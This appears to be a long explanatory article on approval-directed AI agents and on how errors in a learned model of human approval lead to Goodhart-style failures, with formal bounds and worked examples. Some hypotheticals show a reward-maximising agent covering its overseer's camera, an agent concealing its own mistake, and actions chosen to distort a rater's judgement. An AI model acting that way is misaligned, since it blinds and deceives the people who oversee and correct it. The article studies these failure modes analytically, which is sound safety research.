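# How errors in a learned model of human approval affect an agent's behaviour

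## What is an approval-directed agent, and how can its predictor be wrong?

An approval-directed agent is a proposed kind of AI system that chooses each action by estimating how highly a particular person, its overseer, would rate it. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that behave as people intend. It is an alternative to agents that pursue a goal directly. A goal-directed chess program looks for moves that win, while an approval-directed one looks for moves its overseer would think good. Because no overseer can rate every action, the agent uses a learned model to predict the ratings. Some of the model's errors affect the agent's actions, and researchers disagree about how much harm they do.

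Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published the idea of approval-directed agents on 1 December 2014. His essay also appears as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. Christiano imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

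Arthur acts on the ratings Hugh would give, and Hugh usually doesn't rate anything, so he can oversee many Arthurs at once. The imagined Hugh can also spend far longer on a decision than it is worth, with help from assistants, powerful computers and even hindsight. But Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the quality of its decisions can't exceed the ability of the weaker party. At chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may lose.

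An agent that maximises expected approval can also choose badly even when it predicts approval accurately. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. The problem is Hugh's scale, which gives a needless detour the same rating as a fatal crossing. Christiano suggests that Hugh rate what was sensible given what Arthur knew, or give ratings that reflect how bad each outcome is, and preferably do both. For example, if Hugh gives a needless detour 0.999 and keeps 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.999 and Arthur takes it.

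### Considered, given and predicted approval

Three different ratings are in play for any one action, and it is easy to run them together.

Considered approval, A, is the rating the overseer would give after long thought, knowing the relevant facts. In a later Arbital article, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano writes it as a function V(a), the extent to which the operator would consider a to be a good action "upon reflection". Given ratings, H, are the ratings people actually supply as training data. Predicted approval, Â, is the learned model's estimate, the only one of the three that the agent can consult when it acts.

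According to Christiano, A requires less reflection than one might fear. In his example, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To guide the choice, Hugh only has to work out which box is the better bet given the AI's evidence, so he needs to know what the AI knows but not where the diamond is. People could therefore feasibly carry out the reflection with existing AI systems, in sessions of perhaps a week, and the results could be used as training data. Christiano concedes that it is a big open question whether such sessions would leave people well enough informed to judge the AI's decisions. This amounts to asking how far H will be from A.

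Take a dull example. Arthur handles Hugh's correspondence, the landlord has sent a lease renewal, and one possible action is to reply "Yes, happy to sign." If Hugh spent an afternoon with the lease he would find a new clause that makes him pay for the boiler, and he would give that reply 0.2. So A = 0.2. But Hugh rates drafts in the evening, after work. He sees that the rent is what he expected and gives it 0.8, so H = 0.8. The predictor, meanwhile, has learned from a few hundred of these evening ratings, most of them about dentists and deliveries, that short friendly acceptances do well. It estimates 0.95. The whole error splits into two parts:

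Â − A = (H − A) + (Â − H)

0.75 = 0.6 + 0.15

More evenings of rating would shrink the second part of the error but not the first, because a better model of a hasty rater predicts that rater's hasty judgments more accurately.

Errors can also enter earlier, in A itself. After his afternoon with the lease, Hugh might approve of asking the landlord to strike the clause, and the landlord might take offence and let the flat to somebody else. Hugh would then lose the flat even if the rating and the prediction both matched his best judgement. Longer reflection may not fix this. Christiano worried that thinking for a very long time could change the overseer's priorities, and he was more comfortable with what someone would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

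### Kinds of predictor error

A predictor of human approval can get worse in at least four ways, and an agent's behaviour may depend on which of them occurs.

The mildest kind of error is random noise. Â is higher than A for some actions and lower for others, with no pattern, and the errors average zero. Too few ratings or a rater whose mood varies will cause this. As the noise gets worse, the typical error grows but the average stays at zero. More data of the same kind reduces the noise.

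A predictor is biased when its errors on some class of actions tend in one direction. Hugh overrates any document with a familiar first page, so the predictor does too. Christiano mentions a more troubling case, in which Hugh rates certain actions highly because he does not understand them. A biased predictor gets worse when its average error on a class of actions moves further from zero, or when the class gets bigger. More ratings from the same hurried Hugh don't help, because they repeat the mistake.

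The predictor can also be wrong about actions that rarely appear in the ratings. The Arbital essay concedes that data of the form "X leads to Y" are much more plentiful than data of the form "the user approves of X". For an unfamiliar action, the predictor has to extrapolate, and its estimate may be far too high or far too low. This kind of error can get worse even if the predictor stays the same. If Arthur gains access to Hugh's bank account, for example, many of its possible actions are suddenly unlike anything Hugh has rated. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of difference between the situations in the training data and those in which a system operates.

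Decay is distribution shift over time. Suppose Hugh has a child and stops approving of meetings at seven in the morning. A predictor trained on last year's ratings still predicts that he will approve. "Degrading" here means that the gap between Â and the current A widens as the latest ratings get older, and it widens faster when Hugh's life and views change quickly. One of Christiano's sketches for learning approval from examples contains a partial remedy. At each step, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected approval and records what it observes next. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time, and Arthur updates its model when he does. This works as long as Hugh keeps entering ratings. Christiano thought the scheme was promising but said he would not want to use it where the stakes were high.

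A standard accuracy test detects only some of these errors. Engineers usually hold back part of the ratings and check the predictor against them, which measures the distance from Â to H. This test misses any bias that the raters share, because the held-back ratings contain the same bias as the training data. It also misses errors on unusual actions that nobody rated.

### Three ways to use the same predictor

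An agent can use Â in several ways, and the rest of the argument depends on the differences between them. Below, s denotes the agent's situation and a denotes an action, with a subscript for the time step.

- An agent that picks the top-rated action when it acts computes Â(sₜ, a) for every available action and takes the action with the largest value. This is Christiano's procedure more or less as he wrote it.
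- A policy trained myopically on approval is a learned mapping, usually a neural network, from situations to actions. Training makes an action more likely when its predicted approval at that same step is high. Ratings at later steps contribute nothing. After training, the network outputs an action directly and need not compare alternatives or consult Â at all.
- A reward-maximising agent aims at the largest expected total, Â(s₁, a₁) + Â(s₂, a₂) + … + Â(s_T, a_T), over T steps. Since each action affects the situations that follow, the agent can accept a poor rating now in return for better ones later.

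Suppose Arthur has made a mistake and can either tell Hugh or keep quiet. Telling him has a predicted rating of 0.6 today and leads to ratings of 0.7 on each of the next two days. Keeping quiet has a predicted rating of 0.5 today and leads to ratings of 0.9 on each of the next two days. An approval-directed Arthur and a reward-maximising Arthur would choose differently, even with the same predictor and the same errors. The approval-directed Arthur tells Hugh because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, while the reward-maximising Arthur keeps quiet because the three-day total is 2.3 rather than 2.0.

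Approval-directed agents can still act with foresight. Christiano advises Hugh to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences, so an agent can spend years on a project if Hugh approves of each step. The foresight comes from the rating of each step, and the agent does not also choose actions to raise its later ratings.

Training the myopic policy on approval, or any agent on reward, does not by itself make that signal the agent's goal. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, objects to the common phrase that models "get reward". He says models don't currently experience reward as an event they can remember; training updates their parameters so that they act differently in future episodes. Christiano drew a related analogy with evolution in 2014. Natural selection favoured reproductive fitness, yet people don't reliably maximise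 it, and an agent that earned high approval in tests likewise need not seek approval elsewhere. A network trained on a long-run total might learn only habits that happened to score well, and one trained a step at a time might, in principle, pursue a goal over many steps that nobody asked for. Models trained on reward may still come to seek it, and Turner has since moved towards expecting that they will.

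### Goodhart's law

Each of these designs puts optimization pressure on predicted approval, which is a proxy for considered approval, so Goodhart's law applies. The law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. For example, exam results track learning reasonably well until schools start teaching to the exam.

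David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that had all been called Goodhart's law. Hugh's correspondence can illustrate each one.

- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so whoever selects the highest score also selects favourable noise. Among fifty drafts of nearly equal merit, the one with the top predicted rating is probably one that the predictor has overrated.
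- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range and comes apart from it far outside that range. Hugh likes polite letters, and the draft with the highest predicted rating thanks the landlord nine times.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together without the first producing the second, so pushing on the measure leaves the goal where it was. Hugh gives high ratings to letters that begin "As we discussed", because he has already settled those matters by telephone, and Arthur starts writing "As we discussed" to people Hugh has never rung.
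- Adversarial: somebody with other aims learns what scores well and supplies it. The landlord notices that Arthur agrees to anything headed "standard renewal" and puts that heading on a lease that is nothing of the kind.

Random noise alone can produce the regressional case. The extremal case can arise when the predictor's training data has gaps and the agent searches for actions with high scores. The adversary in the last case could in principle be the agent itself. The Arbital follow-up acknowledges that if people rate actions from descriptions, training may favour actions whose description alone distorts the rater's judgement.

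### Turner's question

On 10 October 2019 Turner published *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them. Turner liked the book, but he thought the approach depended on getting one component after another right enough, starting with the machine's ability to identify, within its own model of the world, the human whose preferences it should learn. He suggested Christiano's Arthur as a design that seemed more robust, and wrote, "Errors in prediction almost certainly don't produce a policy adversarial to human interests."

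A commenter was less sure, because an approval-directed agent also has to learn, or be told by its designers, what "considered it at length" means, and it needs a model of the present user as the starting point for that reflection. Turner replied that he had only begun to read Christiano's work and held his opinions lightly. He was comparing how the two designs fail, whether or not they share a particular problem. He imagined engineers using powerful machine learning to train a predictor called Approval from examples, and an agent that at every step takes whichever action Approval rates highest. This design, he wrote, "seems to fail much more gracefully as the quality of Approval degrades?"

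Christiano used the phrase "fail gracefully" in 2014, mainly about small mistakes in specifying the agent. Turner applies it to a learned predictor that gets worse. For his question, failure is graceful if performance falls gradually as the predictor worsens and never drops far below what would have happened without the agent. Failure is catastrophic if the agent destroys much of the value that existed before anyone switched it on.

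## How much does one choice lose when predicted approval is wrong?

Suppose Arthur chooses the action with the highest predicted approval from a list. Call this action â, and let a* be the action on the list with the highest considered approval. The loss is A(a*) − A(â), the considered approval Arthur gives up by relying on the prediction. It depends on how large the predictor's errors are and which actions they affect.

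### When every prediction is close

If Â is within ε of A for every action on the list, the action Arthur takes is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The proof has three steps:

- The predictor overrates Arthur's choice by at most ε, so A(â) ≥ Â(â) − ε.
- Arthur takes the action with the highest prediction, so Â(â) ≥ Â(a*).
- The predictor underrates the best action by at most ε, so Â(a*) ≥ A(a*) − ε.

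Together these give A(â) ≥ A(a*) − 2ε.

The loss can come close to this limit. With ε = 0.1, the best reply to the landlord might have A = 0.80 and a prediction of 0.70, while a worse reply has A = 0.61 and a prediction of 0.71. Arthur sends the worse reply and loses 0.19. In general, the loss equals the amount by which the predictor underrates the best action, plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one, minus the gap between the two predictions. An error that all the actions share causes no loss. If every prediction is 0.3 too high, the ranking stays the same and Arthur chooses as it would with a perfect predictor.

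If a predictor met this condition, the largest possible loss would grow only in proportion to ε. But the condition covers every action Arthur might consider, including ones nobody has rated. Engineers can't check all of these actions, so they usually measure the average error instead.

### When predictions are close on average

A small average error gives no comparable guarantee. Suppose Arthur is choosing among a million actions, and Hugh's scale has no lower limit. For 999,999 of the actions, A is between 0 and 1 and the predictor is exactly right. The remaining action would ruin Hugh and has an A of −1000, but its predicted approval is 1.01. The average size of the error is 1001.01 divided by a million, or about 0.001. Arthur still takes the ruinous action, because it has the highest predicted approval.

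An agent that picked at random would take that action once in a million decisions, losing about 0.001 per decision on average, but Arthur takes it every time. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the bad action, because a test on 10,000 actions drawn at random has a 1% chance of including it. Squaring the errors before averaging them, as many training methods do, gives large errors more weight, but this helps only if the bad action is in the test. The root-mean-square error on those 10,000 actions is about 10 if they include the bad action and zero if they don't.

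If the average error over n actions is δ, the errors add up to nδ, and all of that could fall on one action. The average error therefore guarantees only that the loss is at most nδ, which is about 1001 here. This guarantee gets weaker as the number of actions grows, even if the average error stays the same.

### The optimizer's curse

Most predictors spread their errors more evenly than this, but the highest prediction on a list still tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score.

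In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, there are three options, each with a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected disappointment. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give 0.54 when neighbouring options differ in true value by 1, and 0.07 when they differ by 3. The chance of picking the best option is 73% when the difference is 1 and 98% when it is 3.

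Disappointment is different from loss. When all three options are worth zero, the disappointment is at its greatest, but the choice loses nothing because no option was better. The optimizer's curse makes Â(â) a poor guide to how well Arthur has done, but it doesn't by itself mean that Arthur should have chosen differently.

### Normally distributed errors

To find the loss, we need to know how much the actions differ in considered approval as well as how noisy the predictions are. Suppose that across the available actions A follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The predictor adds independent normal noise with standard deviation s. Predicted approval then has variance 1 + s², and an action with prediction Â has an expected A of

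E[A | Â] = Â / (1 + s²).

With s = 1, for example, half of any high prediction is noise on average. Let m(n) be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of n predictions has an expected value of m(n) × √(1 + s²). Dividing by 1 + s² gives the expected considered approval of the action Arthur takes:

E[A(â)] = m(n) / √(1 + s²).

The factor 1/√(1 + s²) is also the correlation between Â and A, so Arthur keeps a share of the possible gain equal to that correlation.

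| Noise s | Correlation of Â with A | Expected A, best-rated of 100 | Expected A, best-rated of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.77 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 1.22 |

When the noise is as large as the real differences between actions, Arthur loses 29% of the gain that a perfect predictor would give. When the noise is three times as large (s = 3), Arthur loses 68%. The predictions also become far too optimistic. With s = 3 and a hundred actions, the top prediction averages 7.93 while the action is worth 0.79. Performance declines gradually as the noise grows, and searching more actions still helps, but only slowly. At this noise level, Arthur would have to search hundreds of trillions of actions to do as well as with a perfect predictor and a hundred actions.

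The expected A never falls below 0, the average for the list, however large s gets, so at worst Arthur is choosing at random. How much harm that does depends on the list. A letter picked at random from a hundred sensible drafts is probably fine, but a random sequence of bank transfers could leave Hugh much worse off than if he had no agent.

If Arthur's designers know how noisy the predictions are, they can correct for it. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior estimate, which here means dividing Â by 1 + s². This removes the expected overestimate, and it can change the ranking of actions if s varies between them. For example, a familiar action with a prediction of 2 and s = 0.5 has an expected A of 1.6, while an unfamiliar one with a prediction of 3 and s = 2 has an expected A of 0.6.

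### Heavy-tailed errors

The results for normal errors rely on very large errors being extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. Very large errors are still uncommon under such a distribution, but they are much more likely than under a normal one, which changes how to interpret a very high prediction.

Suppose an action has a predicted approval of 10, and A is normal with variance 1, as before. If the noise is also normal with s = 1, a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10, so a top score is good evidence of a good action. If the probability density of an error x instead falls in proportion to 1/x⁴, a true value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as a true value of 5 with an error of 5. A top score is then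 mainly evidence of a large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this for an agent that takes a random action from among those whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected A of the chosen action approaches the average over all actions, so in the limit the agent does no better than if it had ignored the scores. The theorem assumes that the error is independent of A and subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and that A has a finite mean and an upper tail sufficiently lighter than that of the error. They also proved that the expected A grows without limit as the threshold rises if the error is independent of A, the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, and A has a finite mean and no upper limit.

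The "catastrophic" in their title refers to losing the whole gain from optimisation and doesn't imply that the agent destroys anything. Independent error can't make Arthur's choice worse than a random one on average, however heavy its tail. A better action needs less upward error to get the highest score, so selecting for high scores makes better actions more likely to be chosen or, at worst, leaves all actions equally likely.

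El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens on the way to the limit. They distinguish two regimes:

- Under a weak Goodhart's law, further optimisation is useless. In their example the true goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal rises and then levels off. With an error 1/256 as variable as the goal, it stays at about 0.99.
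- Under a strong Goodhart's law, further optimisation is harmful compared with stopping earlier. If the error in the same example follows a power law, the expected value of the goal rises, then drops sharply and ends up at its average of 0.5. Among the top scorers, a higher score now goes with a lower value of the goal.

For errors with a power-law tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, it may be counterproductive to narrow the field beyond roughly the top half. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply generally when the goal also has a power-law tail, because the result then depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the score is an excellent guide at the very top. In one example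 where the error's tail was heavier, greater selectivity became counterproductive only at around the top one in four million.

### Limits on how far the policy may move

So far Arthur has been free to choose whatever scores highest. Engineers who train a policy on a learned score often restrain it by penalising its KL divergence from the policy they started with. This penalty is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models on a learned model of human ratings. If P is the new policy's distribution over outputs and Q is the original policy's, the divergence is the sum over outputs of P × ln(P/Q). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P favours outputs that were rare under Q. Engineers hope that a policy kept close to the original will produce outputs that the predictor scores accurately.

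Kwa and colleagues proved that this restraint can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original policy has a probability of 1/t³ of producing an output that scores above t. A new policy could raise the probability of scoring above a million from one in a quintillion (10¹⁸) to one in 100,000. That would add at least 10 to the average score with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. Using a high enough threshold in place of a million would give the same gain with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the original scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the probability of scoring above 1,000 to one in a hundred would require a divergence of about 5,000.

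Their theorem covers language models, assuming that each step adds a piece of text and that the score depends only on the finished text. If the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. If considered approval, A, is light-tailed, such a policy has almost the same average A as the original. This holds even if the error depends on A. If A and the error are instead independent and light-tailed, and A has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches an arbitrarily high A as the penalty is relaxed.

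Training won't necessarily find a bad policy just because one exists. Kwa and colleagues point out that these low-divergence policies are one family among many that score well, and that training would more likely raise the score and the divergence together. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. A policy that already produces a bad output occasionally can make that output score even higher without diverging further from the original policy. Once the average score is large, losing some quality elsewhere lowers it relatively little, and they think A will probably end up near its original level.

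Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the score would rule out the problem. A model with a limited input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they can be heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Bounding the score would not help in the million-action example, though, because the ruinous action needed a prediction of only 1.01, and its error was large because A was so low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the same possibility that overrating can have a long tail when the goal has a long lower tail, even if the score has no long upper one.

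The evidence on real predictors is limited and fairly reassuring about the tails of their scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models that score text, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Starling's scores looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a language model, but their distribution on 30,000 random strings was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found none that would let a policy gain much at a low divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average score at a divergence of about 13. The researchers caution that a stronger search might find better strings.

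Independent light-tailed errors shouldn't cause overoptimisation, yet experimenters have seen it in language models. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because the errors depend on A.

### When the overrated actions are worse than average

Arthur does worse on average than a random choice only if the actions that the predictor overrates are worse than average. This can happen even if the score is a good guide to most actions. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible outputs, where the score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that raters rewarded.

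| Output | Probability at the start | True quality | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common outputs correctly, and its correlation with quality across all three outputs is about 0.88. Sampling from the starting policy gives an average quality of 0.743. An agent that takes the top-scoring output always picks the bad one, which has a quality of 0.4.

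Choosing the rare, bad output instead of the good one loses 0.5. The score underrates the good output by 0.28 and overrates the bad one by 0.24. Together these errors total 0.52, which exceeds the true difference of 0.5, so the bad output scores 0.02 higher. Neither error is extreme, and the loss doesn't depend on heavy tails. The rare output only has to be bad and score slightly higher than the good one.

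A policy trained with a KL penalty shifts to the bad output more gradually. In Gans's model, training multiplies each output's probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and harder optimisation. As λ falls to 0.05, average quality rises to 0.86 because training mostly replaces fair outputs with good ones, so someone who stopped there would have seen only improvement. Quality then falls to 0.78 at λ = 0.01 and 0.55 at λ = 0.005 as the bad output takes over, and it approaches 0.4 as λ approaches zero.

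Normally distributed errors can also do harm, but an ordinary test would reveal the problem. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to be correlated with the goal, which here is A. If C is the covariance between the error and A, the factor 1/(1 + s²) becomes (1 + C)/(1 + s² + 2C). They prove that when the error varies less than A, a case they call benign, expected A keeps rising as selection gets stricter, although the correlation between score and A among the top scorers fades to zero. When the error varies more than A, the factor can turn negative. With s = 3 and C = −2, the best-rated of a hundred actions has an expected A of −1.02, compared with 0.79 for independent noise of the same size. But the predictor would then have a correlation of −0.41 with A over the whole list, so anyone who tested it would reject it. In Gans's example,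 the correlation is high and positive, and the failure is confined to an output that appears 2% of the time.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worst case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. The error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse actions, so the very highest scores tend to belong to very bad actions. In a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi found, the goal averages 1 and can't go below 0, and the worst actions tend to get the largest errors. Strict selection pushes the goal towards 0, and it falls faster when the errors have lighter tails. To predict the harm, we therefore need to know which actions have the large errors, not just how heavy the tails are.

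Dependence between the prediction error and actual approval, A, can also limit the gain without doing any harm. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, A is normal with variance 1. The predictor adds normal noise with variance 4 to actions with A between −1 and 1, and is exactly right about all the others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy group, because a large positive error is far more common than a very high A. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected A as 0, but it should be 1, because the noisy actions with A nearest 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. With either limit, the gain stops growing even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed.

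*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on this work to argue that the strong regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation, because the conditions for a better outcome are narrow, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems show what follows from each kind of error, but establishing that default would also take evidence about which kind actual predictors have. The claim about the breaking point has more support. In Gans's example, nobody could tell from the quality of the two common outputs where the decline begins. Someone would have to examine the rare output and find that it was bad.

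## Why can planning over many steps make the same errors worse?

An action affects which situation Arthur faces next. The losses calculated so far ignore this because they come from a single choice from a single list. When Arthur plans ahead, a wrong prediction about a situation it has never been in can change what it does now.

Suppose Arthur has five steps of work to do in a room where Hugh can watch through a camera. Working has A = Â = 1 at every step. At the first step Arthur could instead cover the camera, which has A = −1 and Â = −0.5. The cover can't come off, and from then on every available action has A = −1. But the predictor has almost no ratings from rooms with covered cameras, and it gives all of these actions Â = 3.

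| Plan | Predicted approval, first step | Predicted approval, five steps | Considered approval, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work throughout | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Cover the camera first | −0.5 | 11.5 | −5 |

The approval-directed Arthur works because the predicted rating for working is 1, compared with −0.5 for covering the camera. The reward-maximising Arthur covers the camera because it compares predicted totals, which are 11.5 for covering and 5 for working. Both use the same predictor, which correctly ranks covering below working at the first step. The reward-maximising Arthur accepts the low first rating because it expects four high ratings afterwards, but all four predictions are wrong. Hugh's ratings stay fixed throughout, so this problem doesn't depend on the agent changing them. Researchers have trained agents on a similar choice in an experiment called Camera Dropbox.

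Arthur can go wrong without looking far ahead. In a two-step job, it would compare a total of 2 for working with 2.5 for covering the camera, and would still cover it. It would also do so over five steps if each step counted only half as much as the one before. In a longer job, a smaller overestimate is enough to make covering look better than working. The later ratings have to be above 1.375 over five steps, but only above 1.015 over 101 steps.

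Now suppose the predictor also gets the first step badly wrong and rates covering the camera at 1.2. The approval-directed Arthur compares 1.2 with 1 and covers the camera too, so both versions end up with a true total of −5 instead of 5. Choosing one step at a time stops overrated later situations from influencing Arthur's choice, but it doesn't prevent errors in the current comparison or limit their later effects. Here, the mistake lowers Hugh's rating of the first step by 2 and the total over all five steps by 10.

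### Errors that every action in a situation shares

Once the camera is covered, the predictor overrates everything Arthur could do by the same amount, 4. As in a single choice, an error shared by every action doesn't change which one an approval-directed agent picks, even if the agent is already in the room. A reward-maximising agent also compares situations with each other, so the error gives it a reason to get into this one.

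Some training methods don't correct this kind of error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models the true reward as a learnable part that depends on the action plus an arbitrary part that depends only on the context. It compares a predictor fitted to the rewards with one fitted to the differences in reward between two actions in the same context. Taking differences cancels the arbitrary part and removes the bias it would cause, although for linear models it can make the estimates noisier. The agents in this analysis make one choice per context, so leaving out the cancelled part doesn't make their choices worse.

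An agent that plans across situations needs to know how they compare. If Hugh only ever compares two actions in the same situation, his answers give no direct information about how an hour in one room compares with an hour in another. The overall level of Â in each room then depends on arbitrary details of training, and a reward-maximising agent adds those levels up as if they were ratings. An approval-directed agent never uses them. Hugh could fix part of the problem by comparing whole five-step sequences, because those comparisons would constrain the totals.

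Errors also accumulate faster when they repeat. If the errors at 100 successive steps are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of only 10. But a learned predictor is a fixed function, so it makes the same error whenever the same situation recurs. An agent that stays for 100 steps in a situation overrated by 1 collects a total error of 100. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves an extreme case, in which a reward-maximising agent prefers the one state with the highest observed reward, although that state's true reward is the lowest possible. Errors in at most two states are enough to give the agent the maximum long-run regret, meaning the largest possible shortfall from the best policy. The proof requires a set of possible environments broad enough to include such a case.

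### Worst-case bounds

The standard bounds don't show that an approval-directed agent has a better worst-case guarantee, though these examples might suggest it. The bounds use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes each step count less than the one before. With γ = 0.99, for instance, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

Suppose first that Â is within ε of A for every action in every situation. The predicted total for any policy is then wrong by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ). The reward-maximising agent picks the policy with the highest predicted total, so its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), by the same argument that gave 2ε for a single choice. This bound assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows how its actions change its situation.

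The approval-directed agent's loss depends on what Hugh's ratings measure. If he rates only the immediate merit of an action, Arthur can make short-sighted choices even with a perfect predictor. Suppose instead that Hugh rates long-run value, the total Arthur would get by taking this action and then acting as well as possible, and that Â is within ε of it. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). At each step, the chosen action is worth at most 2ε less than the best one, if Arthur acted perfectly afterwards. He may lose up to another 2ε at the next step, discounted by γ, and so on, and these maximum losses add up to the bound.

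The two formulas are identical, but ε is in different units. With γ = 0.99 and per-step ratings between 0 and 1, totals range from 0 to 100. Suppose each predictor is accurate to within 1% of its own scale:

- For the reward-maximising agent, ε is 0.01 and the bound is 2.
- For the approval-directed agent, ε is 1 and the bound is 200, which is more than there is to lose.

At equal relative accuracy, the worst-case bounds are therefore better for the reward-maximising agent. However, rating long-run value spreads the ratings out. In the camera example, working would get 5 and covering would get −5, so the errors in the two predictions would have to add up to 10 before Arthur covered the camera, compared with 2 for per-step ratings. Whether this helps depends on how much harder it is to predict totals than single steps.

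Singh and Yee also warn that an agent can stay within a bound on lost reward and still fail at its task. If the task is only to reach a goal and discounting is strong, a policy that never reaches the goal can have almost the same total discounted reward as one that goes straight to it.

Both bounds also use the largest error anywhere, so they don't show how each agent comes to encounter that error. In the camera example the largest error is 4, and five undiscounted steps give a bound of 2 × 4 × 5 = 40, but the loss is 10. That loss equals the amount by which the predictor underrates the best plan (0), plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen plan (16.5), minus the gap between the two predicted totals (6.5). With ten actions at each of five steps, a reward-maximising agent chooses from 100,000 plans, and those with the highest predicted totals tend to pass through overrated situations.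 An approval-directed agent loses value only through wrong choices in the situations it reaches, and it doesn't steer towards situations because it expects high ratings there.

### Low average error in the wrong places

A predictor's average error on an accuracy test can be far smaller than its average error over the steps a reward-maximising agent chooses. Suppose one in 10,000 test ratings comes from a room with a covered camera, where the predictor's error is 4, and the predictor is exactly right on the rest. Its average error on the test is 0.0004. The reward-maximising Arthur spends four of its five steps in that room, and the average error over its five steps is 3.3.

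If the test covered every combination of situation and action, a low enough average error would still rule this out. When each combination makes up at least a share p of the test ratings and the average error is δ, no single error can exceed δ/p, so the reward-maximising agent loses at most 2δ/(p(1 − γ)). But for any fixed δ above zero, a test can sample the dangerous room so rarely that this bound is too loose to be useful. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) examines this gap between low training error and high regret.

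Experiments on planning with learned models suggest that the best planning horizon depends on how accurate the model is, though most of them involve errors about what will happen next rather than errors about approval. *POMRL* (2022) builds on work by Jiang and colleagues, who defined the best horizon as the one that minimises the total loss from short-sightedness and model errors. In its experiments, the agent knows the true reward and estimates the effects of its actions from samples, and the best horizon gets longer as the number of samples increases. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon on four simulated control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual setting.

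However, long horizons don't always cause the failure. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a planner whose success rate fell from 94% to 26% when the goal was four times as far away. With the same model but a different score to optimise, the planner succeeded 98% of the time at both distances. The new score was learned, and with a less accurate model of the environment it led to success only 34% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler score. That model's imagined future states had drifted from real ones, so the learned score had to extrapolate. The same problem would arise if an agent used a predictor of approval to rate imagined situations.

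### The geometry of Goodhart's law

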